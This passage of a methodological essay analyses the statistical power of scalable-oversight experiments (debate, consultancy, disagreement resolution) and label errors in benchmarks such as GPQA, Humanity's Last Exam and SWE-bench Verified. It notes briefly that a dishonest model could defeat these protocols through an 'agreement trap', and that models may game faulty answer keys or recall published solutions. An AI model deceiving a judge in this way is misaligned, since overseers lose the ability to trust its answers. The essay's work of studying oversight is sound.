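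| Questions | Chance of detecting a true 5-point difference | Smallest significant gap (points) | Average gap among significant results (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| 128 | 18% | 9.4 | 12.1 |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 25% | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| 448 (GPQA Main) | 49% | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| 934 | 80% | 3.5 | 5.6 |

The assumed 30% rate of discordant questions is fairly favourable. If judges scored 60% and 65% under the two protocols and their successes were unrelated, 47% of the questions would be discordant and the power on 198 questions would drop to 18%.

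Significant results also overstate the effect, as the last column shows. On 198 questions they average 9.9 points, so someone who reads only those results will think that debate helps about twice as much as it does. A second team that repeats the experiment with the same number of questions has a 75% chance of finding nothing significant, and may wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke.

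The exaggeration also misleads people planning the next experiment. A team that believes in a 10-point effect will calculate that it needs about 230 questions for 80% power. If the true effect is 5 points, an experiment of that size has 28% power.

### Which questions the experiments used

Few published comparisons of oversight protocols rely on expert-validated questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions. Kenton and colleagues used the full GPQA set, not the Diamond subset, for two of their nine tasks. In one of these two, debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the answer.

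The other experiments used different material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where hidden tests or an exact match determine whether an answer is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) used reading questions from QuALITY and hid the passage from the judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues did not have experts in the relevant fields check the statements they wrote.

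These other experiments still give evidence about how large the differences between protocols tend to be, but they can't establish how well a protocol works when the judge lacks the specialist knowledge that GPQA tests.

### Differences too small for the sample

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions for each task. If a judge gets 60% right on one task, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points, and a gap between two protocols has to be about that large to be significant. They therefore pooled tasks of the same type. Five were "closed" tasks, where the judge sees everything the debaters see: exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and GPQA. Together these had 640 questions, a fifth of them from GPQA.

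On the closed tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters, debate beat direct answering when GPT-3.5 was the judge (p = 0.037). With Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge, the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). The p-values come from a paired permutation test, which swaps the two protocols' scores at random within each question, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

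The two p-values don't show that debate helps one judge and not the other. They correspond to gaps of about 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors. If both gaps favoured debate, the two results are nearly the same but fall on opposite sides of an arbitrary significance threshold.

The first result is also weaker than it looks, because Kenton and colleagues tested four judges. Debate did worse than direct answering with the other two, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even if both of those p-values were tiny, Holm's method would compare 0.037 with a threshold of 0.025, so the result would not be significant after the correction. The data support little more than Kenton and colleagues' summary that debate has a small benefit or none on such tasks.

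They also found that several changes to the set-up had little effect, including more rounds of debate, worked examples for the judge, and choosing the most persuasive of four candidate arguments. These findings rule out large effects only. With 30% discordant questions, 640 questions give 80% power for a true difference of about 6 points. The single task with images had 128 questions, which puts the figure at about 13.5 points. (Most questions were judged in both answer orders and the results averaged, which lowers these figures a little.)

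Carro and colleagues' results with model judges have a similar weakness. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% after reading debates (p = 0.044). These percentages fit 168 and 179 correct verdicts out of 198, but the verdicts come from about 100 items, each debated in two orders, so the effective sample size is probably well below 198. When the judges had no assigned prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 was the only one of eight models to improve significantly. Gemma-3-4B got significantly worse, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

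*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has more informative null results because it used more questions. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer, a critic of the same strength agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The paper scores judges by macro-F1. For each class of answer, correct and incorrect, the F1 score combines the share of answers in that class that the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it assigns that label. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most answers are correct.

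| Debaters and judge | Questions | Gain from debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 976 programming problems | +14.0 | +10.5 to +17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 976 programming problems | +1.4 | −0.9 to +3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 976 programming problems | −0.2 | −3.4 to +3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 120 puzzles | +14.0 | +6.1 to +22.7 |
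| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 120 puzzles | +15.7 | +6.2 to +25.8 |

(A few exclusions make the real numbers of questions slightly smaller.)

For the two pairings without a gain, the paper calculates minimum detectable differences of about 3.3 and 4.6 points. It rightly concludes that debate gave no improvement larger than about 3 to 5 points, rather than no improvement at all. On 198 questions of the same kind, the minimum detectable differences would have been about 7.3 and 10.2 points. A null result would then not have ruled out a gain that many developers would want.

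### What a large difference establishes

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a protocol they call disagreement resolution. They had two models answer each question independently and kept only the questions that exactly one model got right. In debate, each model must defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict, and then keeps its own answer or adopts the other one. The exchange ends when the models agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

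This left 126 GPQA questions for one pair of models and 101 for the other. The last column of the table gives cautious intervals, calculated from the accuracies assuming that the judge's successes under the two protocols were unrelated.

| Models and questions | Judge | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Difference (points) | Significant in Jiang and colleagues' test | Cautious 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
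| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 126 | GPT-4o-mini | 63.9% | 67.5% | +3.6 | No | −8 to +15 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 126 | Gemma-3-4B | 50.0% | 65.9% | +15.9 | Yes | +4 to +28 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, 101 | GPT-4o-mini | 69.2% | 77.2% | +8.0 | Yes | −4 to +20 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, 101 | Gemma-3-4B | 46.8% | 74.3% | +27.5 | Yes | +15 to +40 |

The 8-point difference is fragile. It amounts to about eight questions, and by the paired formula a lead of eight is significant only with about 17 or fewer discordant questions. Even with 16 discordant questions, 12 won by disagreement resolution and four by debate, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.08. Jiang and colleagues also applied the ordinary 5% threshold to each of 12 comparisons across their three question sets.

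Chance can't plausibly explain the 27.5-point difference, and it probably can't explain the 15.9-point one either. A hundred questions are enough to detect effects of that size, but determining what caused them is harder.

Both large differences involve Gemma-3-4B, a very small model. Its debate scores of 50.0% and 46.8% are what choosing at random between the two models' answers would produce. Under disagreement resolution, the judge had little left to decide, because the models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions across the three sets. GPT-4o-mini, the judge whose behaviour Jiang and colleagues report, accepted the agreed answer almost every time. Accuracy was therefore nearly the same with either judge (67.5% and 65.9% for the first pair, 77.2% and 74.3% for the second). The experiment shows that two models that confer do much better than a very weak judge choosing between their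 answers.

On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4 alone was right 60.3% of the time and Kimi K2 Thinking 65.4%. Always trusting the stronger model would have beaten debate with the Gemma judge by 10 and 19 points. Disagreement resolution with the same judge beat that rule by 5.6 and 8.9 points, but gains of that size are much harder to distinguish from chance on about 100 questions.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that both protocols are vulnerable to a dishonest model. This limits what the large effects mean for oversight. A judge who nearly always accepts what the models agree on offers no protection if that answer is false. Jiang and colleagues call this problem an agreement trap.

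The size of the effect also depends on the mix of questions. Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding questions at random until each model was right on about half of those left. The percentages fit 100 and 68 remaining GPQA questions. In table order, the four differences grew to +9.5, +24.5, +14.7 and +31.9, because debate did worse on the balanced questions while disagreement resolution hardly changed. Debate had apparently gained from judges' tendency to side with the stronger model.

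Their data also allow a comparison between debate and double consultancy, in which each model makes its case over five turns without seeing the other's. On GPQA, debate's advantage was +3.0, −2.2, +2.5 and +1.6 points. If 30% of questions are discordant, a gap must reach about 10 points to be significant, so these results don't show whether the exchange of arguments adds anything.

A large sample doesn't remove the uncertainty about causes either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* first found a gain of 14.0 points for debate over consultancy with its largest Qwen pairing on 976 problems. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain was 7.3 points, with an interval from 4.5 to 10.3, entirely below the interval for the original result. With a stronger judge and the original prompt, the gain was 3.3 points, and with both changes it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The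 gain shrank because judges did better after consultancy, while debate scores hardly changed. Each interval covers only the noise from the choice of questions for one set-up, and the choice of set-up affected the gain more.

The paper also proposes a rule for predicting when debate will help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. The first condition separates the three pairings that gained from the two that didn't. But the sample for this claim is five pairings, not 976 questions. A measure unrelated to the gains would still rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten. The paper also considered other measures that failed to separate the two groups, which makes a chance match more likely. It acknowledges the small number of pairings and presents the rule as a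 hypothesis.

### Experiments with human judges

Human judges cost more than model judges, and they remember what they have read. Most comparisons are therefore between different people, and the intervals are wide.

Michael and colleagues found that human judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy (p = 0.04). Rahman and colleagues report a 4.7-point advantage for debate in one comparison (p = 0.2). Only the first result is statistically significant, so the two could appear to conflict.

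A reader can recover approximate intervals from these figures. A two-sided p-value of 0.04 means that the 10-point gap is about 2.05 standard errors, so the standard error is 10 ÷ 2.05, or 4.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 19.5 points. The same calculation for Rahman and colleagues gives −2.5 to +11.9. The intervals overlap from about 0.5 to 11.9 points, and a true advantage of 5 or 8 points would fit both studies well. The studies also differ in topic and design, so the true advantage may differ between them, but these numbers alone are not evidence of a contradiction.

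Carro and colleagues report their main result as two separate tests. Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and went from 51.25% to 48.75% in the consultancy group (p = 1.0). These percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, each judging one item. The paper concludes that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

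Each of the two tests compares a group before and after its protocol, so neither compares debate with consultancy. One protocol can pass such a test while another narrowly fails it, even if the two are equally good. To compare protocols, an experimenter has to estimate the difference between them and calculate an interval for that difference.

The simplest comparison uses the final scores. Judges were 8.9 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24 points. With groups of this size, the minimum detectable difference is about 21 points.

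Comparing the changes is more favourable to debate. The debate group gained 16.3 points and the other group lost 2.5, a difference of 18.8 points. The confidence interval for that difference depends on how many people changed their answers. If a quarter of each group did, the interval runs from about 4 to 33 points and the difference is significant. If half did, it runs from about −2 to 40 points and the difference is not significant.

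But each group's change also depends on its starting score. The debate group began well below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. If all 92 people had guessed again after the debate, the group would have risen to 50% on average, and that rise would have been more than half of the actual gain. The final score of 57.6%, or 53 correct out of 92, has a Wilson interval from 47% to 67% and is not significantly better than guessing. So debate probably helped these judges, but the evidence that it made them reliable, or more accurate than consultancy would have, is much weaker than the two p-values suggest.

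Carro and colleagues compare some protocols directly. In a second version of debate, judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Final accuracy in the two versions differed by only 0.8 points, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, which is compatible with the benefit carrying over fully or not at all. Accuracy in the second version was also not significantly above chance.

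The paper also highlights weighted voting, which gives confident group members more weight, as the most accurate method for human judges. It scored 65.3%, compared with 62.5% for ordinary voting. These percentages are consistent with 47 and 45 correct answers from 72 groups, and a difference of two answers is far too small to show which method is better.

### The number of errors is the real sample size

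A supervisor needs to notice when a model is wrong. An experiment can test this only on wrong answers, and strong models give few of them. A model that scores 95% on Diamond gets about ten questions wrong, and the best score on the Vals AI leaderboard corresponds to nine errors.

Suppose a judge reviews that model's 198 answers and catches five of the nine errors. The catch rate is 56%, with a Wilson interval from about 27% to 81%. The judge may miss most of the model's errors or catch four-fifths of them. If the answer key is wrong for some of those nine questions, there are even fewer real errors to catch.

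A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether the judge catches errors. If nine of 198 answers are wrong, a judge who approves every answer without reading it is right 95.5% of the time. A judge who catches all nine errors but wrongly rejects nine correct answers gets the same score.

Nine errors are almost certainly too few to show a difference between two protocols. Even if one protocol missed none of the errors that the other caught, it would have to catch at least six that the other missed for the difference to be significant. Even measuring a single protocol's catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 errors. A model with the leader's error rate would have to answer about 2,100 questions to make that many errors, and 2,100 questions of Diamond's quality would cost nearly $1.3 million.

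The same count applies to published experiments. Kenton and colleagues studied versions of debate and consultancy in which the model argues for the answer it would choose itself. It chose the wrong answer on 12% of questions in the three tasks with a hidden text, 16% in the five closed tasks and 29% in the task with images.

| Experiment | Questions | Approximate number of wrong answers | 95% margin for a catch rate of 50% (points) |
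|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden text | 384 | 46 | ±14 |
| Kenton and colleagues, closed tasks | 640 | 102 | ±10 |
| Kenton and colleagues, images | 128 | 37 | ±16 |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, programming, largest Qwen pairing | 976 | 257 | ±6 |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, puzzles, Gemini | 120 | 45 | ±15 |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, puzzles, Opus | 120 | 47 | ±14 |
| A model with nine errors on Diamond | 198 | 9 | ±33 |

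(The counts for *Debate Helps Weak Judges* come from the models' accuracy when they answered alone.)

In the puzzle experiments, seeing the critic's opening verdict affected the two judges differently. Gemini 3 Flash approved 20.5 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, or about nine answers, while Opus 4.5 approved 8.5 points more, or about four. Opus 4.5 improved in this comparison because it accepted correct answers that it had rejected when it saw the answer alone. Macro-F1 rose for both judges, so it does not show that the verdict helped only Gemini 3 Flash catch errors. When the later speeches were included, both judges approved fewer wrong answers after debate than after consultancy. The paper reports falls of 7.3 to 10.0 points for the three pairings that gained, which is only about three to five answers in each puzzle experiment.

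**Assigning the wrong answer.** An experimenter can avoid the shortage of wrong answers by telling the model which answer to defend, as Kenton and colleagues did in their main experiments. If a model defended one wrong answer on every Diamond question, the judge would have 198 errors to catch instead of nine, and the margin of error for a catch rate near 50% would fall from 33 percentage points to 7.

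Assigned errors fall on easy and difficult questions alike, whereas a model's own errors tend to fall on difficult ones, where the judge is also likely to struggle. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason that judges did worse with freely chosen answers than with assigned ones when the consultant was wrong, but were about equally accurate with both when it was right. An experiment with assigned answers can therefore make a protocol look better at catching errors than it would be in use.

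The model's arguments may also differ. A model defending an assigned wrong answer is often arguing against the answer it would otherwise have given, and its training to be honest may make it worse at this. When a model has made a real mistake, it can draw on the reasoning that led to the answer, which may be more convincing.

Assigning answers also makes errors far more common than they are in practice, which can reverse the ranking of two protocols. For example, suppose judges accept 90% of correct answers and catch 50% of wrong ones after consultancy, but accept 80% and catch 70% after debate.

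| Share of answers that are wrong | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Judge's accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 33% | 77% | 77% |
| 5% | 88% | 79.5% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern resembles what Kenton and colleagues found when the model chose its own answer. Compared with consultancy, debate made judges much better at catching wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting correct ones. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers apply the error rate they expect and decide how much worse it is to approve a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

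Both kinds of result can come from the same data. For the version with free choice, Kenton and colleagues reused the existing consultations, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. An experiment on Diamond could do the same, using all 198 assigned errors for precision and the few natural errors as a rough check on realism.

Jiang and colleagues selected questions on which two models disagreed. Each question they kept has one wrong answer that a model actually gave, so no judging effort goes to questions without an error. But the method leaves out questions on which both models make the same mistake, where a second model is least likely to alert the judge. It also yields fewer questions as models improve. Two models that each miss ten Diamond questions can disagree on at most 20, and on fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

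## Conclusions that changed with the choice of subset

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports scores for all three GPQA sets. Claude 3 Sonnet beat GPT-4 by 4.7 points on GPQA Diamond but lost by 1.0 point on GPQA Main, the 448-question set that includes all of Diamond. A reader could therefore cite the paper to argue that either model was better at science.

A result may change with the subset by chance, since a smaller set gives a noisier score. The subset may also contain a different kind of question, or fewer label errors (wrong entries in the answer key). More questions would reduce the noise, a narrower claim would account for the difference in kind, and a corrected key would remove the label errors.

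### How to tell the explanations apart

To test for chance, an evaluator can compare the subset's score with the scores of random draws of the same size from the full set. With results for individual questions, a computer can draw 198 of GPQA Extended's 546 questions thousands of times and count how often the score moves as far as it did on Diamond. With only the total scores, a formula gives the spread of those draws:

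standard deviation = √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* × (*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the size of the full set, *n* the size of the subset and *p* the accuracy on the full set. The last factor corrects for the overlap between the two sets and is zero when the subset is the whole set. If a model scores 50% on Extended, 95% of random draws of 198 questions will give a score within 5.6 points of 50%. Random selection alone could therefore explain a smaller shift on Diamond.

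To test whether a subset's score shifted because it contains different kinds of questions, the evaluator can match the random draws to the subset on a known feature. For example, each draw could have the same numbers of physics, chemistry and biology questions as Diamond. If Diamond's score is unusual among unrestricted draws but ordinary among matched ones, the mix of subjects explains the shift.

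It is even simpler to compare a model's accuracy on the questions that stayed with its accuracy on those that dropped out. *The Metanym Game* (2026), which ran twelve models on Diamond, provides an accidental example. A limit on answer length cut off 50 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, and the model got 81.8% of the other 148 right. On a second attempt at the unfinished questions, it got 22 of 37 right (59%), a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.01). Grading only the finished answers would therefore have overstated its accuracy. The limit also cut off more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but that model did about equally well on both groups of questions (86.3% and 86.7%), so leaving out the unfinished ones would have made little difference to its score.

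Grading the same answers again with a corrected key shows whether label errors affected the score. The questions and answers stay fixed, so only the key can change the score. The people who correct the key should not know which system would benefit. If they also rewrite a question, the models have to answer it again, and the new score reflects both a better key and a slightly different question.

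### The same models on three GPQA sets

The scores below are for prompts without worked examples. Anthropic took the GPT scores from GPQA's makers. The last column gives the range that would contain the results of 95% of random draws of 198 questions from Extended, assuming one run per model.

| Model | Extended (546) | Main (448) | Diamond (198) | Shift from Extended to Diamond (points) | Range for random draws (points) |
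|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.8% | 49.1% | 50.4% | +1.6 | ±5.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.0% | 38.5% | 40.4% | +2.4 | ±5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 38.1% | 39.5% | 35.7% | −2.4 | ±5.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34.7% | 35.2% | 33.3% | −1.4 | ±5.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.4% | 28.9% | 28.1% | −0.3 | ±5.0 |

None of the shifts reaches half of what chance allows for single runs. With five worked examples in the prompt, all five models scored higher on Diamond than on Extended, and the largest shift was 4.1 points, for Opus. Anthropic averaged Opus's Diamond scores over ten runs because single runs varied so much. Averaging narrows the range that chance allows to perhaps ±4.3 points, so Opus's shift is still just within it.

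The change in ranking is also compatible with chance. Sonnet trailed GPT-4 by 0.1 points on Extended but led by 4.7 on Diamond. If the two models disagreed on 40% of the questions, about 18% of random subsets of Diamond's size would shift the gap by at least that much. The shift would be significant only if they disagreed on fewer than about 19% of questions, which is unlikely. Each model got about 38% right, so they would disagree on 47% if their successes were unrelated.

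These scores don't show that Diamond was harder for models, although Zollicoffer and colleagues call it GPQA's "hardest curated subset". Diamond's filter removes questions that non-experts can answer, which should lower scores, and questions on which experts disagree with the key, which should raise them because some of those keys are wrong. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

A larger experiment with newer models also found small shifts. *VeRA* (2026), which presents a method for generating new versions of test questions, made 871 variants of Diamond's 198 questions and ran 16 models five times on both sets. The average score was 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants, and the top two and bottom two models kept their places. But Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 79.9% to 83.4%, moving from eighth place to third. That is a large change for an average of five runs, though it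 is the largest of 16 shifts. Language models checked the variants' answers, so new label errors could have contributed.

### Scores from different subsets in one comparison

A comparison can also mislead when its two scores come from different sets. Comparing Sonnet's 40.4% on Diamond with GPT-4's 39.5% on Main gives Sonnet a lead of 0.9 points, but Sonnet led by 4.7 points on Diamond and trailed on Main.

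The sets' similar names make them easy to confuse. Mercor's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard lists 198 tasks but describes the set as 448 questions. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) gives 69.7% as the accuracy of PhD experts on GPQA and cites the GPQA paper, but that figure comes from OpenAI's experts, who answered only Diamond. Anthropic writes that experts score "in the 60-80% range" on the Diamond questions, but GPQA's experts scored about 81% on Diamond and 65% on the unfiltered set.

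### An oversight result that changed sign

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with disagreement resolution, in which the two models may change their answers. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, disagreement resolution was 3.6 points better on GPQA, but debate was 3.6 points better on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

| | GPQA | SuperGPQA |
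|---|---|---|
| Questions | 126 | 153 |
| Judge's accuracy after debate | 63.9% | 68.3% |
| Judge's accuracy after disagreement resolution | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| Advantage of disagreement resolution (points) | +3.6 | −3.6 |
| Cautious 95% interval (points) | −8 to +15 | −14 to +7 |
| Share of questions that Claude got right | 60.3% | 69.3% |

The 7.2-point gap between the two results is not statistically significant (p = 0.37), with a conservative 95% interval from about −9 to +23 points. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about 900 questions from each set, assuming the judge is right under only one protocol on 30% of the questions.

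Chance is one possible explanation for the change, and the mix of questions is another. Debate beat disagreement resolution by 3.6 points on the original mix of SuperGPQA questions, but lost to it by 9.0 points on Jiang and colleagues' balanced sample, where Claude and GPT-4o were each right on about half of the questions. Debate had done well on the original mix because the judge nearly always sided with Claude, which was usually right. Based on a calculation from the two sets of percentages, the judge was right after debate on roughly 95% of the questions that Claude had answered correctly, but on only about 8% of those that GPT-4o had.

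If Claude had been right on 60.3% of the SuperGPQA questions, as it was on GPQA, interpolating from the same percentages gives disagreement resolution a lead of about 2.3 points, close to its lead on GPQA. These estimates are rough because only about 94 questions remained in the balanced set, but changing the share of questions Claude got right is enough to change which method leads. A claim that debate suits SuperGPQA's subjects better would therefore have little support.

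Results on a third set, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, are harder to attribute to chance. With the same models and judge, accuracy after disagreement resolution was 67.5% on GPQA and 38.6% on 88 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The interval for that 29-point drop is about 16 to 42 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to Claude, whose confidence predicted its correctness less well on harder questions.

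Label errors could also have contributed. If a question's answer key is wrong and the models come to agree on the true answer, the grading counts their agreement as a failure. Regrading the 88 transcripts with a corrected key would show how much this matters.

### What re-checking did to scores and rankings

Humanity's Last Exam has many errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted the question repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The next table gives scores on the text-only questions, first for all of them and then for those whose wording or answer changed.

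| Model | Whole set, before | Whole set, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
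| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

After the correction, every model scored 8 to 12 points higher on the whole set, and the ranking stayed the same except that one tie was broken. A claim about which model was best would still hold, but it would no longer be true that the best model could answer only 40% of the questions.

On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. Judging from the scores, these questions make up about a quarter of the text-only set, or at most about 650. If GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed on a third of them, GPT-5.2's new lead of 2.3 points is about one standard error, so its first place is uncertain.

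The check may have been biased towards models, because reviewers are more likely to look for errors in the key when several models agree on a different answer, and correcting such errors raises models' scores. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but that model gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

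A short formula shows why rankings often survive. Suppose a share *e* of the questions is flawed, and a model is right on a share *a* of the sound questions and matches the key on a share *q* of the flawed ones. The gap between models A and B is then

score gap = (1 − *e*)(*a*_A − *a*_B) + *e*(*q*_A − *q*_B)

If both models match flawed keys equally often, the second term is zero. The errors then shrink the gap slightly but can't change its sign. If 8% of the questions are flawed, for example, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4.6.

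Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath had a similar outcome. Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. Epoch AI had underestimated the error rate. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it reported knowing of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The update a month later addressed errors in 42%.

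Errors matter more when they cluster in one part of a set. For MMLU-Redux, Aryo Gema and colleagues re-annotated 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Overall MMLU rankings are probably still reliable at the average error rate, but a virology score means very little. Using only the 43 sound virology questions would remove the errors, but the score would have a margin of about ±15 points at 50% accuracy.

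OpenAI created the software test SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 existing problems and keeping the 500 that passed. It has since abandoned the set. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. So at least 16% of the full set was faulty, even if the other 362 problems have no faults. A system that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

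Because OpenAI audited problems that a model tended to fail, it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. It also found that models had learned from the published solutions, a problem that correcting the answer key can't fix. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but scores on that set have climbed quickly too, from 23.3% to 80.3% of the 731 public tasks within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of that set.

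A re-checked set may still contain errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical signals to flag suspicious questions for an expert in sets that another team had already revised. The expert found 16 more invalid questions.

### Invalid questions left in Diamond

According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of Diamond's 198 questions, or about 16, may be invalid, and concludes that "at least 90% of the benchmark is valid". If 16 are invalid, a model that answered every valid question correctly and never matched the answer key on an invalid one would score 182 out of 198, or 91.9%.

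The best models already score higher than that. The top model on the Vals AI leaderboard has the equivalent of 189 correct answers, so it must have matched the answer key on at least seven of the 16 invalid questions. Random guessing among four options would do this about 8% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' tests, or about 191 correct answers. That would require at least nine matches, which would happen by guessing less than 1% of the time.

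So either Diamond has fewer than 16 invalid questions, or the models often choose the keyed answer when the question is faulty. The latter is quite possible because, as one of GPQA's creators notes in a post on NYU's website, many mistakes are predictable, such as typing errors and common misconceptions. The question about Kraus operators was faulty, yet an expert could still find the intended answer by elimination. The post suggests that once scores pass the share of sound questions, further gains mostly reflect skill at predicting question writers' mistakes. Models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

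When models score near 95%, the flawed questions can decide their ranking. The gap on valid questions becomes very small, so the second term in the formula above can outweigh it. If two models answer all 182 valid questions correctly and guess on the other 16, their scores will typically differ by about 2.4 questions, or 1.2 percentage points. First and fourth place on the Vals AI leaderboard are about two questions apart.

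Only specialists can tell which questions are invalid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in models' answers and flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed (3.6%), compared with 4.6% of all the questions in its collection. On the flagged Diamond questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on an option that the key marks as wrong. The paper attributes this to tempting wrong options, which GPQA's writers included on purpose. But strong models would also converge on one option if it were correct and the key were wrong. The paper treated all the GPQA keys as correct because non-experts can't judge them, so its six flags remain unverified.

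### What to report about a subset

A paper should name the exact set and give the number of questions. "GPQA" alone could mean 546, 448 or 198 questions, and Jiang and colleagues don't specify which when they describe their data. If some questions dropped out, for example because answers ran over a length limit, the paper should also report how many and how they were graded. In *The Metanym Game*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first-pass accuracy was 41% with unfinished answers counted as wrong, less than half its accuracy on the answers it finished.

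The version of a benchmark's questions and answer key matters as much as the benchmark's name. FrontierMath scores from before the correction of June 12, 2026 are not comparable with later ones, and the same model can score 33% or 43% on Humanity's Last Exam depending on the version. Papers should therefore give both the version and the date of the run.

A description of the filter should include its exceptions, but several papers leave out Diamond's exception for an expert's clear mistake. Readers also need to know whether the filter used answers from any of the systems being compared, because a subset of questions chosen because one model got them wrong will make that model look weak.

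Finally, a paper should say whether its researchers chose the subset before they saw the results. If two systems are equally good and a researcher can report whichever of three subjects shows a difference, the chance of a significant result is about 14% instead of 5%. *The Metanym Game* gives dates that rule out one form of this problem. It generated its own test on May 29, 2026 and ran Diamond on June 13, so the Diamond results can't have influenced the test's content. A researcher who picks a subset after seeing the results can still report it as exploratory, alongside the score on the full set. Publishing the results for each question would let readers run the random-draw test themselves.

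## Getting more information from the same expert budget

Anyone who can use GPQA Diamond can get 250 more questions at no extra cost by using GPQA Main. Experimenters mostly choose Diamond because its filter should have removed more of the questions with wrong answer keys. That choice makes sense only if the harm from a few wrong keys outweighs the benefit of the extra questions.

### A small clean set or a larger one with more errors

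A judge in a debate usually chooses between two answers. Suppose the key to such a two-option question is wrong with probability *e*, at random. On a discordant question, a wrong key credits the win to the wrong protocol. If the true difference between two protocols is *d*, the expected measured difference is

(1 − *e*) × *d* + *e* × (−*d*) = (1 − 2*e*) × *d*

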